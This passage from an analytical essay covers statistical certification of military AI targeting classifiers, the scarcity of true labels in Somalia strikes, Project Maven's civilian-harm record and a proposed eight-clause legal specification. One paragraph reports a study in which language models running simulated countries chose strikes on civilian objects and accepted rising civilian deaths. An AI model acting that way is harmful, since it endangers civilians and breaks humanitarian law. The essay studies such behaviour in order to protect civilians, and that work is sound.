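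The margin between the true error rate and the limit matters much more. With a limit of 10 per cent, a rise in the true rate from 5 to 9 per cent cuts the margin from five points to one, so chance variation in the measured rate must also be a fifth as large. That takes about 25 times as many cases, because the variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. An exact calculation gives nearly 30 times as many, partly because error counts vary more at 9 per cent than at 5.

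A limit of 10 per cent is far too lax for attacks on people. With a limit of 1 per cent and a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, the same method requires about 1,900 flags for a single group. At a true rate of 0.9 per cent, it requires roughly 60,000, more names than Lavender's list reportedly held at its peak. Developers therefore have little prospect of proving that a classifier meets the standard if it barely does, and they do better to improve it than to keep testing it.

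More groups still require more test cases in total, because each group needs its own. Developers short of data can merge groups, but merging may hide the people who most need a separate check. Priye and colleagues warn against merging groups that the law or fairness requires developers to keep apart. When they did not allow merging across meaningful categories in one set of language tasks, the share of cases they could certify fell by 17 to 25 percentage points.

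Tests on working systems show how quickly a stricter standard can reduce the share of decisions that the available evidence can certify. One language model chose the right software tool to call 83 per cent of the time. At a required precision of 80 per cent, 79 per cent of its calls could be certified, but at 90 per cent only 17 per cent could. Certifying its four types of tool separately reduced that to 9 per cent. These certificates apply only while conditions stay the same as in the test.

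### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An army usually wants to use the same test data to choose a threshold and to check it. If it tries many thresholds and keeps one that passes, it is more likely to accept a bad one. If 20 bad thresholds each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by treating each threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise. In the simplest version, developers list the thresholds from strictest to loosest before they see the test data. They test them in that order, stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. The procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes by luck, so if each test has a 5 per cent risk of passing an unsafe threshold, the risk for the whole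 sequence is also 5 per cent.

In this invented example, the army allows at most 1 per cent wrong flags.

| Threshold | Flags checked | Wrong flags found | Most errors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 700 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 7 | 4 | Fail, so stop |

The army uses 0.95. Seven errors in 1,000 is an error rate of 0.7 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3 per cent. The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so the army still needs a minimum probability for each person on it.

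Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise with less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add one imaginary worst-case error to the test results and choose the loosest setting whose average loss is still within the limit. For a cap on the false positive rate, this means

(civilians flagged in the test + 1) / (civilians tested + 1) ≤ cap

With a cap of 0.012 per cent and nobody flagged, 8,333 civilians are enough, a third of the earlier 25,000, because the procedure guarantees only an average. If many armies followed it, their average false positive rate would be within the cap, but about 37 per cent of them could end up with a threshold that exceeds it. Civilians under one army's system therefore need the stronger guarantee. In the paper's test on images of gut polyps, the limit on missed pixels was 10 per cent. The average over 1,000 random splits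 of the data was 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the measured rate was above the limit in many splits.

The method also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. The number of civilians flagged meets this condition, because raising the threshold can't add anyone to the list. The false discovery rate doesn't meet it, because the share of wrong flags can rise with the threshold. If a civilian such as the journalist Ahmad Zaidan has one of the highest scores, raising the threshold removes fighters from the list but leaves him on it. The 2022 paper proves that the guarantee can fail almost completely when the condition isn't met.

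*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such cases, including errors among the inputs a selective classifier answers. The guarantee then includes an extra term that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when developers remove a single case from the data. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, the test has 1,000 cases, and the largest such move averages five places in the ranking. The extra term is then about one percentage point, so the method can guarantee an error rate of only about 2 per cent. A classifier that ranks its cases well usually has a more stable threshold and a smaller extra term.

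*Learn then Test* assumes that developers draw the test cases independently from the population the system will face. Conformal risk control needs only a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means the next real case could just as easily have been one of the test cases. An enemy who changes behaviour to avoid detection breaks both assumptions. Both methods also require someone to know which flags were right.

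### Why true labels are scarce in war

Membership in an armed group is harder to confirm than a medical diagnosis, which a doctor can often check with a biopsy. Armed groups keep their membership secret, and people may disagree about whether a driver or a cook belongs to one. A strike can destroy the phone, documents and body that might have settled the question. If the attacker doesn't control the territory, investigators may never reach the site.

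On 1 April 2018, a US strike near El Buur, Somalia, killed five people during the campaign against the armed group al-Shabaab. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) described all five as terrorists, but admitted a year later that they included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). The military's inquiry concluded that the victims' identities might never be known, although Truthout names them as Luul and her daughter Mariam and describes a reporter meeting their relatives in Mogadishu. Anyone who trained or tested a classifier on AFRICOM's original report would have counted the woman and child as correct flags.

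Amnesty International researchers interviewed 150 people about American strikes in Somalia, and none had ever spoken to a Somali or American official about the strikes. Brian Castner, an adviser to the group, told The Intercept (2019) that U.S. Africa Command did not appear to investigate on the ground. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that in the first half of 2019 the command tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded, but it acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

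In March 2019 AFRICOM said that it had killed more than 800 people in 110 strikes since April 2017, and that all of them were terrorists. A statistician who accepted those labels could conclude that fewer than 0.4 per cent of the dead were civilians. A larger sample would not correct errors in the labels. If 5 per cent of flags were wrong but investigators recognised only one wrong flag in ten, the recorded error rate would be 0.5 per cent. The system would pass the test of 1,900 flags about four times in five, even though its true error rate was five times the limit.

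Official labels can also change long after an attack. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged these deaths, from attacks in Yemen in 2025, in a report to Congress that became public in August 2026. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes a strike in a campaign for which the US military said it had used AI to identify targets. Months later, the military accepted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. For Somalia, official labels are no longer available because AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It had acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 by early December, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

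Cases that never lead to an attack usually get no label. An army that investigates only its strikes learns nothing about the fighters its system missed, or about the civilians whom reviewers correctly removed from the target list. Captured people are easier to identify than the dead, but soldiers capture the people they can reach, who may differ from the people they bomb.

A test meant to protect civilians should count unresolved cases as errors. Suppose investigators check 299 flags, confirm 269 as fighters and cannot settle the other 30. Dropping the 30 would leave a sample with no errors, which would seem to show an error rate of at most 1.1 per cent. But if all 30 were civilians, 10 per cent of the checked flags were wrong. Unresolved cases are probably harder than the rest, so leaving them out makes the system look more accurate than it is.

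### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and other objects in images and video from drones and other sensors. In November 2026 the journalist Namir Shabibi published an analysis of Maven's early use as *Maven's dawn* (2026), with Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), with The Intercept. He compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven reached a Somali airbase, according to the reporter Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

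| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher death rate per strike.

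The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. If the two shares correspond to 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if nothing had changed. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take nearly 600 strikes in each period.

The rules for strikes changed in the same years. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the near-certainty rules for strikes there. Lower-ranking officers could then approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules could explain more strikes and civilian deaths even if software played no part, and The Intercept (2025) linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to Trump's relaxed targeting principles. The earlier period was not stable either, since the Obama administration had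 already widened strike authority in 2016 to protect American and African troops, according to The War Horse.

The data have limits too. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven, so the data for the later period include strikes with and without it. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* takes much of its pre-2019 information from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and gives its estimates of civilian deaths as ranges because local reports are uncertain.

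Even perfect records of civilian deaths would not measure Maven's false discovery rate, because a strike on a correctly flagged target can also kill bystanders. Maven's early models also detected objects, not whether people belonged to an armed group. Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was treating its passengers as lawful targets.

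Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the available cases cannot establish AI's role. He also notes that a programme designed to find more targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes. Maven could therefore have increased civilian deaths without making any individual decision less accurate. It could also have made strikes more accurate than they would have been without it under the looser rules. The before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these possibilities.

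### Claims of greater accuracy

The evidence for improvement is no better. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. The summary of its reply contains no error rate and no comparison with strikes planned without the software. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's emphasis on civilian protection to the political challenge of a divided Washington. Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reading of the public record, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that Maven failed to do either.

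AFRICOM's claims of precision depend on how it labels the dead. In early 2020 it still maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, Luul and Mariam. Airwars estimates that declared or likely US actions since 2007, including those after early 2020, killed 91 to 167 civilians. The gap is far larger than any improvement in accuracy that could be measured with either set of figures.

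The Pentagon could settle more of this than outsiders can, because it knows which strikes used Maven. It could compare them with strikes made without it in the same place under the same rules, or compare bases that received the software at different times. It also has far more cases now. Citing Reuters, Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and that no rule requires an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A random sample of 299 would be about 2 per cent of those strikes. Investigators would have to use evidence from outside Maven to establish who or what each sampled strike hit.

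## Writing the legal standard as a specification

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because it sets the permitted speed in advance. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because someone has to judge what is reasonable given the road, weather and traffic. Rules are easier to apply and test, but they handle unusual cases badly, such as by forbidding 55 on an empty road or permitting 50 in thick fog.

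Software needs explicit rules, such as withholding a flag when the score is below 0.99. An engineer cannot program it to "do everything feasible" until somebody has listed what that includes. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) argues that armed forces that adopt AI therefore have to turn the open-ended terms of targeting law into explicit parameters. Those parameters form a specification once they are written down with a test for each.

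The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same question comes up often. A system that scores two million people raises the same question two million times, which favours a rule if someone can write a good one.

### What can be fixed in advance

A few duties in targeting law are already close to rules. Medical vehicles and buildings that display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal are protected unless someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy. Whether an emblem is present is usually a question of fact that needs no weighing. Armed forces also add their own rules, such as no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other sites.

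Other duties are standards, but an armed force can attach a rule to them before an operation. For example, the verification duty requires sufficiently current intelligence, and an officer can decide that for a moving vehicle this means a sighting no more than ten minutes old. Sari describes a similar practice in NATO doctrine, in which planners set "target selection standards" before any target is in view, including how accurately and how recently a sensor must have located an object.

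Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, being a male of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attacking someone. An engineer could adopt this limit almost as written. Testers can remove all evidence except sex and age from a set of files and check that the system flags nobody.

The minimum certainty can also be written as a number, but national manuals offer little help in choosing it. Sari finds that France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", while Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. Only Norway's wording translates directly into a threshold, a probability above 0.5. A clause using that threshold would be testable, but almost half the people on the resulting target list could be civilians.

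### What resists a rule

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance sets three conditions: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to support one side against the other. Vestner considers the first two observable but the third hard to establish, because it depends on what the person appears to intend.

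Even direct causation depends heavily on context. In the guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part, while one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. A camera could record the same lorry and crates in both cases. Vestner expects states to infer participation from patterns of behaviour, as the United States did in "signature strikes" on people whose identity it did not know. Engineers could code such a pattern, but it would only be a proxy for the legal test.

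The same difficulty arises with people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering. Under one proposed test, a person counts as wounded if they need medical help and are committing no hostile act. Vestner thinks systems will either ignore intention or deduce it from such visible signs. But a man lying still beside a rifle may be unconscious or waiting to ambush a patrol, and he can look the same in both cases.

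Feasibility is also hard to write as a rule because no list can include every precaution that a future situation will make possible. Officers can list some precautions in advance, such as another hour of observation whenever a drone is free, but they may then treat the list as their whole duty, even though they must do everything feasible. The list should therefore state the minimum and require officers to look for more.

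Proportionality is hard to write as a rule because no agreed unit measures both civilian harm and military advantage. Developers can adopt a stricter rule so that the weapon never has to judge whether civilian harm is excessive. Sari describes an autonomous weapon that breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. Such a weapon is of little use in a town, where almost any strike may damage civilian property.

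### A specification in eight clauses

The following specification is for a hypothetical decision support system. It combines drone video of a district with other intelligence to find vehicles and buildings used by an armed group, which it proposes as targets. Officers decide whether to attack. Article numbers refer to Additional Protocol I unless the table names another treaty.

| Clause | Legal source | Pass-or-fail test |
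|---|---|---|
| 1. Never flag anything that displays a protected emblem. | First Geneva Convention, Articles 19 and 35; Article 12 | The system flags none of 299 marked objects that it does flag when testers cover the emblem. |
| 2. Never flag anything within 200 metres of a site on the no-strike list. | Articles 52(1) and 57(2)(a)(i) | Testers place a high-scoring object at every listed site. One flag is a failure. |
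| 3. Flag only inside the area and period in the current order. | Article 57(1), constant care to spare civilians | Testers move objects across each boundary and change the clock. One flag outside is a failure. |
| 4. Cancel the flag on a vehicle last seen more than ten minutes ago. | Article 57(2)(a)(i) and (b) | Testers alter the time stamps. One surviving flag is a failure. |
| 5. Flag only at a calibrated probability of at least 0.99. | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | Checkers find no error in 299 flags with scores just above 0.99. |
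| 6. Do not flag when an input is missing or unreadable, or when only one source supports the flag. | Articles 50(1), 52(3) and 57(2)(a)(i) | Testers remove each input in turn. One flag is a failure. |
| 7. Cancel the flag if the camera loses the vehicle, until the system identifies it again. | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Testers swap similar vehicles under a bridge 299 times. No flag passes to the wrong one. |
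| 8. Send no target to a strike unit until a named officer has recorded findings on participation in hostilities, surrender, further feasible checks and harm to bystanders. | Articles 41, 51(3) and 57(2)(a) | Testers leave out each finding in turn. One target sent is a failure. |

The legal sources support these kinds of limit but not the specific figures. No treaty mentions 200 metres, ten minutes or 0.99, so the commander who approves the specification must justify each number. The two-source requirement has a national precedent in the Danish manual, which calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other.

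Engineers can test the clauses on lists, boundaries, time stamps and missing inputs by trying to make the program break them. The clauses on emblems, certainty and lost vehicles depend on what the system perceives, so they have to be tested on sample cases. The 299 cases used are enough to show an error rate of at most 1 per cent, which may be too high for hospitals. The commander can instead require 2,995 cases, enough to show a rate of at most 0.1 per cent.

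The emblem test uses objects that the system flags when testers cover the emblem. Otherwise, a system could pass by giving every ambulance in the sample a low score for another reason, such as its shape, and then flag an unusual ambulance whose emblem it had never recognised. The test also has to cover each sensor separately. Devitt and colleagues point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may not be able to make out a coloured marking. Testing in daylight, in dust and by infrared would take 897 cases. If the system fails the infrared test, it should not flag anything at night unless another source can establish that no emblem is present.

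Every clause must be able to block a flag, whatever the score. Suppose the developers instead treated a protective emblem, such as a red cross on a lorry's roof, as one more sign for the classifier to weigh. A lorry with a score of 0.9999 has odds of about 10,000 to 1 of being a target. If emblems were one-twentieth as common on targets as on civilian vehicles, seeing one would reduce the odds to 500 to 1, or a probability of 0.998. The lorry would still be above the threshold, so the system would flag it despite the emblem.

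Clause 8 covers the matters that are hard to reduce to a rule. Its test can show that an officer recorded a finding on surrender, but a careless reviewer can fill in four boxes in 20 seconds, so the test cannot show that the officer looked carefully or reached the right answer.

### Three cases

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The organisation had reported the hospital's location, and the site was on the no-strike list. According to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off without the list. The coordinates they received led their sensors to an open field, so they looked for a building that matched the target's description and chose the hospital. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched an entry on the list.

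The specification handles this case. Under clause 2, the software makes the comparison automatically, provided it uses the building's position in the camera's view and not the position in the order. If the list is missing, clause 6 prevents the software from flagging anything. Automatic checks matter most in attacks arranged at short notice, when people tend to skip the usual checks. Devitt and colleagues note that the Kunduz strike was arranged at short notice, as were most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen. The crew could still have fired on their own judgement, because the specification controls only what the software proposes.

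The second case is hypothetical. At 10:00 the system correctly flags a pickup carrying two armed fighters, with a score of 0.995. An officer records all four findings, including that nobody is surrendering, and sends the target to a strike unit. At 10:04 the pickup stops, and the men get out, put their rifles on the ground and raise their hands. The camera has never lost the vehicle, the data are fresh, and every clause is satisfied, so the specification permits an attack that Article 41 forbids.

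The commander could add a clause that cancels the officer's findings whenever people leave a vehicle. That would save these two men, but not a fighter who surrenders from the driver's seat because his legs are injured. Each clause covers only the situation that somebody has thought of. The officer who controls the strike therefore has to keep watching and needs the authority to stop it, even when the software flags no problem.

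In the third case, also invented, a drone films fighters firing a mortar from the back of an ambulance marked with a red crescent. Using the ambulance this way can end its protection. Where a warning is appropriate, the protection generally ends once the fighters have had a reasonable time to comply and have ignored the warning. An attack may then be lawful, but clause 1 prevents the system from flagging the ambulance, and the fighters may kill people before somebody stops them.

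An exception for misused ambulances would require software to recognise an act harmful to the enemy and decide whether a warning was appropriate. A mistake in either judgment could kill patients. Leaving the clause unchanged restricts soldiers less than it appears to, since soldiers under mortar fire do not need a flag from the software to defend themselves. They can make the legal assessment themselves and record why they overrode the protection.

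Both errors are reasons for the same design. If a case fails any clause, the software can safely withhold the flag without human judgement, although some targets will escape as a result. If a case satisfies every clause, the software should only pass it to a person, and should never treat the result as permission to attack. Surrender detection fits this design too. If the software detects raised hands, it can cancel the flag, but if it detects none, nobody should conclude that the person is still fighting.

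### Earlier attempts

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in 2007, with funding from the US Army. It was a separate component between the robot's attack planner and its weapon. The governor checked each planned attack against a list of constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It allowed the attack only if no constraint prohibited it and at least one required it. It then looked for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians, and withheld fire if the expected harm was too high for the target's military value.

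Arkin demonstrated the governor in simulation. One scenario resembled a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces held their fire on Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. A ban on attacking cemeteries limits where an aircraft may fire, and the simulated aircraft stayed within that limit. The answers to the harder legal questions, who was a fighter and what military value each target had, had to be supplied to the governor as inputs. No armed force is publicly known to have fielded it.

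Devitt and colleagues chose a narrower aim. They contrast a "MaxAI", which would work out everything that is ethically permitted or required, including proportionality, with a "MinAI", which would recognise only what nobody may attack. They consider MaxAI a remote prospect. MinAI could use ordinary image recognition, and they show a standard detection program finding red crosses on tents and lorries in video. Other examples, from trials with two Australian companies, show a person with a white flag and people with their hands up near a rifle. They suggest detecting surrender as a sequence, in which a person holds a gun, puts it down and then raises their hands.

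These examples show that recognition is possible, but they don't show how often it fails in smoke or from several kilometres away. The paper describes the work as a first step. It also proposes that developers be required to protect the training data from tampering and to deliver all of it with the software, so that others could rebuild and check the system. An armed force could add both requirements to the eight clauses above, since neither depends on legal judgement.

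Yasmin Afina's study examines how humanitarian law applies while targeting AI is still being developed. Sari cites her on the problem of matching targets against proxy features instead of the legally relevant ones. Clauses about the system's output cannot solve this problem, because a system trained on too broad a definition of a fighter could pass all eight tests if the people checking its flags used the same definition. The specification should therefore include the definition, and lawyers who did not build the system should relabel a sample of the training data.

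Researchers have also tried to measure compliance by observing what models choose to do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in charge of simulated countries in 90 crises and counted how often they chose to strike civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. All three models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

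In the study, the models accepted an average of 16.5 simulated civilian deaths per strike early in a crisis and 27.7 late in it. A test that presents each case on its own would miss this drift. If a system adapts during an operation, its specification should therefore require testers to run the system through long sequences of cases and apply the same limits at the end as at the start.

For enforcement, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes registering each AI system to a legally responsible person and attaching a machine-readable legal document, which software would check before every act. The document could refer to the law in force at that moment, and the responsible person could revoke the system's authority. The paper suggests treating a military mission plan as such a document.

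This design would help with clauses on areas, dates and approvals, where the main risk is that someone bypasses the check or that nobody can later tell who approved what. It does not supply the missing clauses on surrender or proportionality, which someone would still have to write. The paper lists a formal specification and empirical validation among its open questions.

### The missing American test for emblems

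The most specific recent proposal concerns clause 1. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the Pentagon falls short of its duty to take feasible precautions because it has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The essay proposes pass-or-fail tests, which an algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Before using a system in a new region, the commander would also have to certify that its testing had covered the aid organisations and civilian conditions there.

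Aid workers are easy to mistake for fighters. They travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles. They keep supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and contact armed groups to arrange safe passage. A classifier trained mostly on combat footage may learn to treat all of these as signs of a military unit. The essay cites the Israeli strike in April 2024 on a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza.

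The essay's evidence about the software is thin. Military training data are secret, so the essay can only infer that emblems are missing from them or that developers treat emblems as background. It also suggests that algorithms looking for car bombs may have contributed to strikes on two families who had loaded water jugs into cars, in Kabul in 2021 and Lebanon in 2023. It concedes that outsiders cannot know how the attackers selected those targets. Neither car reportedly carried an emblem, so the proposed test would not have saved the people in them.

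The test is worth running even without those examples, because it requires few resources, the law on emblems is unusually clear, and a failure would reveal a defect before the system had killed anyone. Choosing which markings to include is harder. The three emblems have a fixed legal status, but hundreds of aid organisations use their own logos, and their staff are protected as civilians whether or not they display one. A system could pass a test limited to the three emblems and still misclassify a convoy marked only with a charity's name.

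The essay acknowledges that fighters may misuse emblems, though the law forbids it. Devitt and colleagues expect the same problem and suggest new legal restrictions on deliberately deceiving protective software. Weakening clause 1 after repeated misuse, as a commander may want to do, would put real medical crews at risk because of someone else's crime. Requiring a person to assess each suspected misuse would preserve the protection.

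### Whether numbers displace judgement

Critics of quantification fear that a written number will replace the judgement it was meant to support. They point to the non-combatant casualty value, the American limit on expected civilian deaths per strike. It was designed to send any strike above the limit to a more senior officer, and did not make a strike below it lawful. But the critics argue that it encouraged officers to treat deaths below the limit as already accepted. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018.

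A threshold of 0.99 could have a similar effect. An analyst who sees a score of 0.993 may stop looking, although the law still requires any further feasible check. Procedures that involve no numbers carry the same risk. Sari cites Merel Ekelhof's observation that "the law and the procedure are not the same": analysts can sometimes complete a formal "positive identification" from a single source that does not establish whether an object is a lawful target.

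The ICRC objects on principle, saying that the decision on whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The legal scholar Damian Copeland finds some support for this view in the treaty's wording, since terms such as "doubt" and "recognise" seem to describe what happens in a human mind.

Sari, who rejects an absolute bar, replies that the doubt rule prescribes what happens when information is insufficient, but not who or what must apply it. He adds that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that the equally authentic French text uses a phrase not confined to natural persons. This linguistic argument is modest, because the drafters in the 1970s were hardly thinking of software. His stronger point is that a machine that holds fire when uncertain produces the result the doubt rule requires.

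One reason to write the numbers down is that the software already contains them, if only as an engineer's default. Neither a lawyer nor a commander can object to a threshold that nobody has stated. Vestner credits the legal scholar Marco Sassòli with suggesting in 2014 that AI could make the law clearer, because states would have to specify how they apply it. Investigators can also compare a written threshold with what happened.

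Vestner expects a larger change, in which levels of statistical certainty fixed in advance will probably replace the test of what a reasonable commander would do. He considers it more likely that this approach will spread to human decisions than that computers will have their own law of targeting, as some scholars have imagined. If it does spread, the first armed forces to publish a low threshold could influence what others regard as reasonable.

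The two sides disagree less about some clauses than others. Few critics would want an officer to use judgement to decide whether a hospital's coordinates match a list, and a fixed minimum certainty removes no judgement if people must still assess every case above it. The criticism is much stronger against a number that authorises an attack, such as a fixed count of civilian deaths for each commander killed. The eight clauses contain no such number, but they could still do the damage critics fear if officers who work with them every day came to treat any case that passes as already decided.

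### What reviews, American policy and the Geneva talks require

No international rule requires a state to write a specification like this one. The legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of the Protocol comes closest. A reviewer could approve a system on condition that it passes stated tests and is used only in certain places. But the article sets no minimum accuracy or method of testing. The state reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether anyone examined the threshold.

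The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. As Just Security notes, Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon system. The 2023 version also requires realistic testing and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

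The directive does not define how much judgement is appropriate, set a maximum error rate or require an emblem test. It covers weapon systems, so a program that only compiles lists of names for analysts probably falls outside it. This gap is serious because such programs can influence far more attacks than any single weapon. An armed force could close it by applying the same review to any software whose output can lead to a strike.

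International negotiators have agreed on even less. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on new rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Any of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement because it decides by consensus.

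The meeting ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention so that a few states cannot block the rest, but the main producers of such weapons might then refuse to join.

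The expert group's June 2026 draft gives some idea of what an accord might contain. According to Sari, it would require states to use autonomous weapons only in accordance with humanitarian law and with an appropriate level of human judgement and control, which need not be constant or direct. It also calls for the weapons' critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Several delegations objected that the wording on human control was too vague.

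Nearly all of these terms are standards. The draft does not specify which parts of verification a machine may perform, and it covers autonomous weapons but not software that proposes targets to people. Even if the states adopted it as a binding treaty in 2028, an engineer would still need someone to decide what "adequately reliable" means for a particular system and write down the number.

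## How the threshold and the specification fail when conditions change

A threshold becomes less reliable as the conditions in which an army uses the system diverge from those in which developers tested it. Conditions change quickly in war, and the attacker causes many of the changes. Targets can become rarer or more common, the system can receive inputs unlike its training data, and familiar inputs can come to mean something different. These changes need different remedies, so an armed force has to find out which of them has happened.

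| What changes | Example | Can data without confirmed labels reveal it? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Most fighters leave a district | Often | Rescale the scores |
| Inputs | Snow covers the vehicles | Usually | Label new cases, and abstain until then |
| Meaning of the inputs | Displaced families change phones as often as fighters do | Not reliably | Label new cases |

### When targets become rarer

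Suppose developers calibrate a system in a district where 10 per cent of people are targets, so that nine in ten people who score 0.90 are targets. The army then uses it in a district where only 1 per cent are. In the first district, the odds that a person is a target are 1 to 9 before scoring and 9 to 1 after a score of 0.90, so the evidence behind that score multiplies the odds by 81. In the second district, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 81 to 99, a probability of 45 per cent. The system still displays 0.90, although the person is more likely to be a civilian than a target.

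The correction changes the odds by the same factor for every score. When the base rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, it divides the odds by 11.

| Score displayed | Real probability at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.989 |

To flag only people whose real probability is at least 0.99, the army would have to raise the threshold on the old scores to about 0.9991. It can calculate this without new labels if it knows the new base rate and if targets look the same in both districts, as do civilians. The second condition often fails once a campaign has begun. An army strikes the fighters it recognises most easily, so those who remain are rarer and harder to tell from civilians. Rescaling the scores corrects only for the fighters being rarer.

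Priye and colleagues measured how a changed base rate affects language models that sort requests to a digital assistant. Some requests fit none of the assistant's categories, so any answer to them is wrong. The researchers set the models' cut-offs to reach a precision of 90 per cent, then raised the share of such requests from about 6 per cent, as in the usual evaluation pool, to 30 per cent. With the old cut-offs, precision fell to 75.3 per cent.

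They then gave more weight in the test data to the kind of case that had become more common. With the exact proportions, precision recovered to 93.5 per cent, but the models answered only 45.5 per cent of requests. With estimated proportions, precision was 86.7 per cent, below the target, and the models answered 68.7 per cent of requests. An army would normally have to rely on estimates too, because it does not know exactly how many fighters remain.

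### New weather, terrain and sensors

A change in which images are common matters because classifiers learn from a limited sample. Their scores for unfamiliar images are largely guesswork, but can still be high. The change would not matter if a classifier had learned the correct probability for every possible image.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile taken at an oblique angle. According to Defense One's report of his remarks, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time on images of several missiles taken from almost directly above, but its confidence was 90 per cent. A threshold of 0.9 would have given little protection, because its confidence stayed high when its accuracy fell.

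Bloomberg reported a similar weakness in Maven in 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Some articles on the Iran war, such as one on the website The Slop, still give 60 per cent as Maven's overall accuracy, but that figure is old and image recognition has improved a great deal since. No newer figures for Maven by weather or terrain appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still performs worse in snow.

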